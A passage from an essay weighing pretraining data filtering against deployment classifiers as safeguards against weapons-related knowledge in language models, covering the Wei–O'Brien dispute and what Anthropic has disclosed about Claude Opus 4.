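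The public models have had no instruction training, so they can answer short questions but can't work through a simulated outbreak with a user. With MMLU scores around 45%, they may also fail specialised questions even without filtering. If the unfiltered model scores 27% on questions about rare toxins, it has little knowledge that filtering could remove, and a gap of 2 points would wrongly suggest that the filter is harmless. The models also can't be used to measure how filtering affects threat reports, because their filter treated text about hacking as harmless. A company could run the same comparison on more capable models and on cyber defence, but it would have to train an unfiltered version of each model.

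O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. A defensive test of similar quality might cost about as much, although its developers could at least publish all of it.

### The dispute between Jerry Wei and Kyle O'Brien

The lack of defensive tests is one reason informed people still disagree about filtering. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company decided filtering was the wrong approach to chemical and biological weapons. He said removing only text directly related to these weapons had fairly small effects on what models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. He thought an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make models much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to help less as models do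 more of their own research.

Kyle O'Brien replied that the account was useful but left out most of what readers need to judge it. Wei had not said whether Anthropic ran these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, how careful the filter was, how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost, or whether the tests resembled textbook questions or expert tasks. O'Brien cited his own results, in which a simple filter brought WMDP scores close to guessing without a notable loss in MMLU biology. He accepted that simple filters will probably struggle to filter precisely, and that multiple-choice tests have many limitations.

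The published evidence partly supports each of them. Chen and colleagues' filter cut WMDP accuracy by only 2.9 points, which fits Wei's description of narrow filtering. O'Brien's blocklist had a larger effect, but it removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents, so his result does not show that a narrow filter would have worked. However, his tests showed little of the scientific damage that Wei expects from broad filtering. Those tests would have missed much of any damage in specialised subjects, and Wei gave no measurements of his own. The matched comparison described above could settle this part of the dispute, at least for small models.

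Wei's point about models doing their own research also applies to defensive knowledge. A model that can search the web can find the treatments the filter removed as well as the production methods, so web access reduces both the filter's protection and the loss to defenders. A hospital running an open-weight model without internet access would still lose all the treatment information that was filtered out.

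Wei prefers classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. Their mistakes are much easier to measure than a filter's. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says it will collect users' complaints about wrongly blocked requests and use its monitoring to find out how often it blocks requests wrongly. It can also exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking. A doctor will notice when a classifier blocks a question, but can't tell whether filtering caused a model's vague answer. This is a good argument for using classifiers with closed models, but it doesn't help with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the classifier out.

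### What Anthropic has said about Claude Opus 4

A commenter on this exchange claimed that Anthropic had filtered some text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Claude Opus 4's training data. This was supposedly meant to keep the model below the risk level at which the company requires its AI Safety Level 3 protections. If this is true, Opus 4 would be an important example of a commercial model trained on data filtered this way.

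Anthropic's main documents on the model do not confirm it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for training data, including deduplication and classification. "Classification" could cover a weapons filter, but it could equally mean a classifier for spam or poor writing. Anthropic's list of the protections activated for the launch includes classifiers on inputs and outputs, monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and access controls, but not filtering of the pretraining data. Chen and colleagues published their filtering experiments three months later and did not say that any released model had used the filter.

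The safety tests of Opus 4 can't settle the question either. In one trial, participants spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic decided it could not rule out the need for the stronger protections. If Anthropic did filter the data, the model still helped considerably, but there is no published unfiltered version to show whether it would have helped more without filtering. Participants could also use Claude's research tools, so the trial measured more than the knowledge in the model's weights.

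On another test, with 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, compared with 18 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. This is weak evidence that a filter held Opus 4 back, even though Opus 4 improved on several other biology tests. The scores differ by only one question, and Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

Anthropic's later disclosures also describe its data filtering only in general terms, including the one for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was released sixteen months after Opus 4.
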